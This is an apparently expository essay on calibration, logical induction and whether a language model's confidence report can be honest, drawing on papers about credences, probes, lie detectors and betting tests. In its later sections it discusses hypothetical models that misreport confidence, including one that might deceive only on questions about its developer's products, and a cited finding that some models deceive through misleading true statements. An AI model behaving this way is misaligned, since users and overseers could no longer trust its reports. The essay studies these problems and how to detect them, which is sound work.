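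The statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" seems designed to leave the market without a correct price. At 40 cents the statement is true and its share is worth $1, and at 60 cents it is false and its share is worth nothing. V'yugin's rainmaker used the same trick. Foster and Vohra solved the problem by randomizing the forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, so they can't switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. If a trader wants to buy at one price and sell at a higher one, there is a price in between at which the trader does neither, and the reasoner can announce that price.

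Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the supertrader has no reason to trade. They prove that the resulting prices satisfy the logical induction criterion.

It follows that the price of every provable statement approaches $1 and that of every refutable statement approaches zero. If an efficient program can generate a list of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high prices as they come up, however long their proofs are. Suppose the statement on day n is that the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7. No trader is likely to have time to compute that digit, and if the digits look random to all of them, the prices on successive days approach 10 cents. The reasoner therefore gives each statement a probability of about 0.1 while its digit is out of reach, and moves that probability toward 1 or 0 once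 the deductive process reaches the digit.

The calibration theorem also concerns lists. Suppose an efficient program lists statements that the axioms either prove or refute, and the reasoner prices one a day. If infinitely many of the prices lie between 65 and 75 cents, and the fraction of those statements that are true converges, its limit is also between 0.65 and 0.75. If the limit were 0.9, a trader could buy every share in that price range and make an average of at least 15 cents on each, indefinitely. The requirement resembles multicalibration, with efficient traders in place of a list of classes. But when proofs take a long time to arrive, the prices can be wrong for long stretches before any trader profits from the errors.

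This barely constrains the price of one statement on one day. If the reasoner prices a true conjecture at 1 cent today, a trader who buys a share makes a single gain of 99 cents. The criterion rules out only unlimited gains, so the reasoner could change every price for the first thousand years and still satisfy it. Dawid's valid forecasts could likewise be changed over any finite period and remain valid. The theory guarantees that a price will eventually be right but gives no useful limit on how long this will take. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

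### The Riemann hypothesis at 90%

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that a certain function equals zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

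Suppose that someone had said in 2025 that the hypothesis was 90% likely to be true. The accounts disagree about that number.

| Account | Verdict on 0.9 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective chance | Too low by 0.1 | The chance was already 1 |
| Standard probability | Wrong | Every theorem has probability 1 |
| Hacking | Allowed | The forecaster knew of no proof |
| Good | Allowed | It reflected the thinking done so far |
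| Gaifman | Allowed | The proof lay beyond the reasoning considered |
| Dawid | Neither, taken alone | The test is the forecaster's whole record |
| Logical induction | Neither | Only the long run counts |

Standard probability theory has the implication that is hardest to accept. In 2025 the only coherent confidence in the hypothesis was 1, so a numerologist who was certain of it because of a dream had the correct confidence when no careful mathematician did. The theory correctly describes what someone with unlimited reasoning power would believe, but it is useless as a standard for people in 2025, because nobody could have used it to choose between 1 and 0.

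The accounts that allow 0.9 are too permissive, since most of them would also allow 0.2. The evidence favored 0.9, because computers had checked more than ten trillion of the relevant zeros and found all of them on the line. But numerical evidence had misled mathematicians before. The Mertens conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, had held in every case checked, into the billions, when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. How much the ten trillion zeros should have counted depends on which other conjectures one compares with the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians have no agreed list.

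The proof does give some reason to prefer the person who said 0.9 to someone who said 0.2. The first person's squared error is 0.01 and the second's is 0.64, and the first gave the outcome 4.5 times the probability that the second did. The same comparison favors the numerologist over both. We have to look at the numerologist's other certainties to see that they are a bad guide, which is why I think Dawid's answer is the best one in the table. Under it, we check how often the forecaster's other 90% claims about mathematics turned out to be true, without having to call 0.9 the correct probability of the Riemann hypothesis. But this requires a record of such claims, and a mathematician may live to see only a few famous conjectures settled.

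Good's account fits a chess player better than it fits the people who moved from 0.9 to near certainty in November 2026. Hardly any of them got there by working through the argument, and no one could read 17 million lines carefully. They learned that a computer had accepted a proof, which is an observation about the world, like a thermometer reading of 29.8 °C. Their earlier uncertainty came from both missing information and unfinished reasoning.

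A confidence of 0.9 that the hypothesis was true is different from a confidence of 0.9 that someone would prove it by the end of 2026. A mathematician in 2025 could reasonably have been very confident that it was true and given a proof by that date a probability of 1%. The claim about a proof is a forecast of what people and machines will do, so it is subject to the usual uncertainty about the future.

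### Language models before and after reasoning

In Khaitan and colleagues' test, ChatGPT stated probabilities of its own success on open conjectures. It was severely overconfident about succeeding, but not necessarily about which conjectures were true. A model could be rightly 95% sure that a conjecture is true and still have almost no chance of proving it.

In the flu problem, a mathematics problem from Finlay and colleagues, the model's confidence of 0.8 before reasoning was a forecast that it would succeed. The right value for that forecast was the model's success rate over repeated attempts, even though the answer to the problem was fixed. After reasoning, its confidence of 0.3 was about a mathematical claim, that each person infected 14 others per round, and this claim was false.

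Standard probability would require a confidence of 0 in the claim. On Hacking's or Good's account, 0.3 could be acceptable for a reasoner who had not yet checked it. But the check takes only one multiplication. If each person infects 14 others, there are 15 cases after the first round and 15 × 15 = 225 after the second, which is more than the 196 in the problem. That result would have justified lowering the confidence from 0.3 to 0. Doubt that a single line of arithmetic would remove is much harder to excuse than doubt about the Riemann hypothesis in 2025.

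More reasoning does not always make a model's confidence more accurate. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. Their confidence did not fully reflect the calculation they had already done.

A developer can find some errors of this kind without an answer key, by acting as one of the traders. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.3 to the answer 14 and, when asked separately, 0.8 to the answer 13. A trader who sells the model a $1 ticket on each answer collects $1.10 and pays out at most $1, since the answers can't both be right. Lowering either confidence by 0.1 would stop this trade, but because 13 is correct, only lowering the confidence in 14 would make the model more accurate.

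## Whether honesty about uncertainty on one question is well defined

Two hypothetical models give the same answers to the 1,000 questions about dates and, like the flat forecaster, report 70% confidence every time. Model A has an internal signal that separates the well-known events (90% right) from the obscure ones (50% right). Model B has no such signal, so 70% is the best estimate available to it. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but if A's signal amounts to confidence, A misreports its confidence by 20 percentage points on every question.

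The two models' reports and outcomes are identical, so no test that uses only these can distinguish the models. Calibration therefore does not guarantee honesty on any question. A model can also be honest without being calibrated, for example if it is 90% confident in every answer and says so, but only 70% of its answers are right.

Real models can resemble A. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared several measures of confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models. On 842 questions, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.037, about half the 0.070 for agreement among ten repeated answers. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.171 against 0.147 for agreement. After recalibration, the stated confidences stayed fairly close to the models' average accuracy of 28%, while agreement separated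 right answers from wrong ones better.

So the stated numbers left out information that the researchers could extract from the models. This does not show that the models were dishonest, because the researchers got it by sampling ten answers, and a model that writes one answer may have no access to what the other nine would have been.

### Matching the model's credence

The most natural view is that an honest report matches the model's credence. A's 70% for "1869" is then dishonest if its credence is 0.9. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine whether it makes sense to talk about models this way, and defend three claims:

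- Researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally.
- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

To support the first claim, they quote a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual." This wouldn't be a concern if researchers wanted only calibrated numbers. On the second claim, researchers can use a model's internal states to predict, better than chance, whether a statement it is processing is true. Credences would explain this, but so would desires that happened to correlate with the truth, or a state that registers "true" or "false" without degrees.

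The third claim matters most for a single report. A model draws its stated confidence at random, like the rest of its reply, so a model with a credence of 0.9 might state 90% in one run and 70% in the next. The 70% would be inaccurate, but calling it a lie seems too strong. Averaging many runs would reduce this noise, but the results also depend on the temperature and other settings the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest using the settings closest to those in training, and add that nobody has yet explained why a credence should show up in the distribution of answers.

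Token probabilities have a different problem, since they belong to words and credences belong to claims. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to connect them. Ask the model whether a claim is true, add up the probabilities of every way of agreeing (as) and every way of disagreeing (ds), and ignore all other replies:

credence = as / (as + ds).

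Hofweber and colleagues calculate a model's credence in a claim using only the replies that agree or disagree with it. If a model would agree with a claim about gallium's melting point with probability 0.54, disagree with probability 0.06 and say something else with probability 0.40, its credence is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. Keeling and Street reject this formula because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out on purpose. They want to check whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is high, and they couldn't check this if such replies helped to define the credence. The same reasoning applies when a model says it is 70% confident.

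They also argue that only some models have beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict the text badly. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for those states, and then the rules of coherence apply to them. If such a model has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial, its squared errors add up to 0.52 whether the claim is true or false. With 0.5 in each, they would add up to 0.50, so the incoherent credences are less accurate in both cases. Oddly, this view implies that the base models Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated may have no beliefs to be honest about.

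Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their definition fails for models that can lie. If A also answered yes-or-no questions as though its confidence were 0.7, the formula would give it a credence of 0.7 and its reports would count as honest.

### Looking inside the model

Catching such a model would require evidence of its credence that does not depend on its replies. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes that read a model's internal states. They trained the probes to recognize true statements on several subjects, then tested them on scientific facts. One probe was right 82.6% of the time on the original statements but only 40.8% of the time, worse than chance, on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding more training data, including negated statements about companies, raised the second figure only to 52.6%.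 The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences rather than truth itself.

A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), sets four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to write. A's signal might fail the last standard. The words "Suez Canal" mark an event as well known, and a model could register this without using it as a reason for confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found a hint of this in their own probes, which predicted whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. In nine of 11 tests on factual questions, a simple classifier given only the question's words did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared.

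*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models use an internal state when they rate their answers. The researchers replaced Gemma 3 27B's internal state at the line break just after its answer with one from a low-confidence answer. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. A state from a high-confidence answer raised it. The model's own state at that point also predicted its stated confidence better than token probabilities alone.

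However, a state that produces the report can hardly differ from it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that models encode stated confidence and a signal of calibration in perpendicular directions, which suggests that one could change without the other. A is misreporting if its credence is whatever tracks correctness, but its 70% is accurate if its credence is whatever drives the stated number. Someone has to choose between these definitions before "the model's credence" refers to a single number.

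### Whether different measures agree

The choice of measure matters because the measures gave different results in the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested. The researchers asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels such as "mostly guessing", and as a decision to answer or pass. The rank correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering was worthwhile only if confidence was above 2/3. The models still passed 26.8% of the time when their stated confidence was 90% or more.

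More capable models are much more consistent across their different outputs about the same case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model produced 16 outputs per case, including probabilities, ratings, bets and decisions. The researchers inferred a single number for each case from some of these outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Predictions from a single stated probability achieved over 90% of that performance above chance.

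This is good evidence that "credence" is a useful description of such models, at least for events described in a prompt. The small models were rating their own answers, which may be harder. But the credence is also less stable than one might expect. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability, about half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences in the reasoning. A model could therefore report 70% in one conversation and 80% in another and be honest both times.

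Detecting a single dishonest report remains very difficult. A lie detector needs to be tested on models known to believe the opposite of what they say, and Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that existing test models often fail this requirement. The deeper objection to the credence account is that a model may have several internal quantities that could each count as its confidence, so a report could match one and contradict another. This objection is strong for small models and considerably weaker for the most capable ones.

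### Stating a frequency

Another account avoids mental states by treating "70%" as shorthand for a claim about a class, such as "70% of this model's answers about dates are right." Once someone names the class, the claim is true or false, and anyone with an answer key can check it. A report is dishonest if the model has evidence that the rate it gives is wrong for the class it names. Without a class, the report is incomplete, as Hájek thinks a question about Alfred's probability is.

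This makes honesty easy to check but also easy to achieve. A can truthfully say that 70% of its answers about dates are right while leaving out that the canal is one of the well-known events. A doctor who quoted the survival rate for all patients after seeing a patient's excellent test results would mislead in the same way. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive through misleading statements that are not false, so checking only for falsehoods would not be enough.

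Requiring the model to use the narrowest class it can recognize would rule out A's evasion, but it would not settle which class to use for the Swahili question about gallium. The model can truthfully give its rate for chemistry or its rate for Swahili, but either rate alone will mislead.

A frequency claim also changes the subject from a single case to a class of cases. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses Amy, who is 50% confident that a package has arrived. She isn't thinking about how often packages arrive, and she knows that the objective chance is already 0 or 1. Lennertz defends the view that her credence is a thought about how strongly her evidence supports the claim that it has arrived. This view would avoid the change of subject, because a report of confidence would be about the package or the canal and would still be true or false.

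But a person can have conclusive evidence without knowing which answer it supports. Suppose a reliable mathematician tells Amy that the package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true, and she can't work out whether it is. Her evidence supports arrival to degree 0 or 1, and she knows this, but 50% is still a sensible confidence. Lennertz replies that she can accept 50% as a guide to action without believing that it is the true degree of support. If she honestly reported 50%, she would then be telling others what she is prepared to act on, which is close to reporting a credence and can't be checked by counting.

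### Judging the policy

A third possibility is that a single report is honest or dishonest only because of the reporting policy that produced it. A's policy is to say 70% whatever its internal signal indicates, so its report on the canal is dishonest. B gives the same report honestly, because its policy is to use all the information it has. On this account, honesty depends on whether the model's reports leave out information that it uses elsewhere.

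*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for this. An honest report should contain everything the model knows that affects its decision, so once we know the report, the decision should not help us predict the outcome any better. Suppose both models may answer or pass, and the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80%. A reported 70% for every question. If it answers the ones about well-known events and passes on the others, 90% of the answers it gives will be right, compared with 50% of those it withholds. B can't produce this pattern, so the test can distinguish A from B where calibration could not.

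Yamin and colleagues applied the test to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, in four medical diagnosis tasks. In all 16 combinations, one version of the test showed that the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities. The amounts were often small. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama. The missing information may have an innocent explanation, since a model that rounds its probabilities also leaves information out. The researchers acknowledge that the test can also miss concealment. If A chose to pass on every question, as someone with 70% confidence should, the test would not detect that it was concealing what it knew.

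Some developers use a looser standard. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes honesty as agreement between a model's confidence and its actual ability, measured by whether its answers are correct. This conflicts with the ordinary meaning of honesty on either of two readings of "ability". If ability means the success rate over all 1,000 questions, A and B are equally honest. If it means the success rate over repeated attempts at each question, a model that sincerely overrates itself on one question counts as dishonest.

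The policy account is the most practical of the four for a developer, who can change how a model reports but will never examine most of its individual reports. It is much less useful to a person with one question. A model might report faithfully on 995 questions and misstate its confidence on the five that concern its developer's products. Its policy would look honest in almost any test, but someone who asked about those products would be deceived. A tester could examine those questions as a separate group, but would first have to suspect that this was the right group to choose.

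### Dawid's forecaster

Dawid's forecasts for people such as Cain combine personal betting odds with a public record. On this account, a report is dishonest if the forecaster would bet at different odds from those reported, and it earns trust if the forecaster's earlier forecasts did well.

A single bet can reveal that a person is lying about their confidence in one answer. Someone who reports 70% for "1869" should refuse to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is right. If they buy it eagerly, their real confidence is probably higher. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this test does not carry over to language models. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Promising a model a payment based on its Brier score has the same problem.

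Hypothetical bets still provide some evidence. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act when the choice was presented as a bet, but that this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Even so, a model's stated odds may be inconsistent with each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports forecasts on 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and day. A trader who exploited the inconsistencies among the answers of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, could have made an average profit of 0.2% of the amount staked, and at least 1% in six of the 100 cases. These inconsistencies are small, and an inconsistent forecaster can be sincere, but they make it harder to say which odds the model actually holds.

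A's record at 70% is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. It fails Dawid's strictest test only if the information base includes whether an event is well known, and in that case B fails too, because it ignores information it was allowed to use. The record therefore shows whether a forecaster is worth consulting but, unlike the bet, is little evidence of whether it is sincere.

The main objection to relying on Dawid's account here is that a forecaster with an excellent record can still lie about the canal. The account's advantage is that it separates whether one report was sincere from whether the forecaster's numbers are reliable, and reliability matters more to most users. Someone who needs the date of the canal's opening is better off with an unreflective forecaster who has a good record than with a sincere one who is usually wrong.

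### Naming the class and the information

A report is easier to judge if it includes the source of its number. The table shows four reports that a model with A's abilities could attach to "1869".

| Report | What the reader learns |
|---|---|
| 70% | A number with no stated basis |
| 70% of my answers about dates are right | A checkable rate that ignores which event this is |
| 90% of my answers about well-known events are right, and this is one | A checkable rate that uses what the model can recognize |
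| The same 90%, from memory, without looking the date up | Also what the number leaves out |

The fuller reports let readers correct for information the model lacks, such as the fact that a search engine has already failed to answer their question. A full report about gallium would give both rates, 90% for chemistry and 60% for Swahili, and note that no test covered the two together. If it included the model's own estimate of 77%, it would also have to note that the estimate depends on an assumption about how the two rates combine, so that readers could distinguish this judgment from the recorded rates.

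An answer with 20 factual claims would need 20 such notes, and few people would read them. The notes also require records that a developer may not have. Even with the notes, a model could choose a flattering class, such as the well-known events (90%) instead of the openings (80%), and few readers would object.

The model's description of the class may be unreliable. Levinstein and Herrmann expect a model asked about its beliefs to produce a suitable reply without consulting the internal states that hold them, and a model asked for the basis of its 90% could do the same. It would be safer for the developer's software to look up the rate and attach it to the answer. The reader would then have a trustworthy frequency, but it would come from the developer's records rather than from the model's own report of its confidence.

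A fuller report also doesn't settle what the reader should do. Someone who needs a probability of at least 75% before using the melting point would go ahead if given only the 77% figure, but now has 90%, 60% and 77% to consider.
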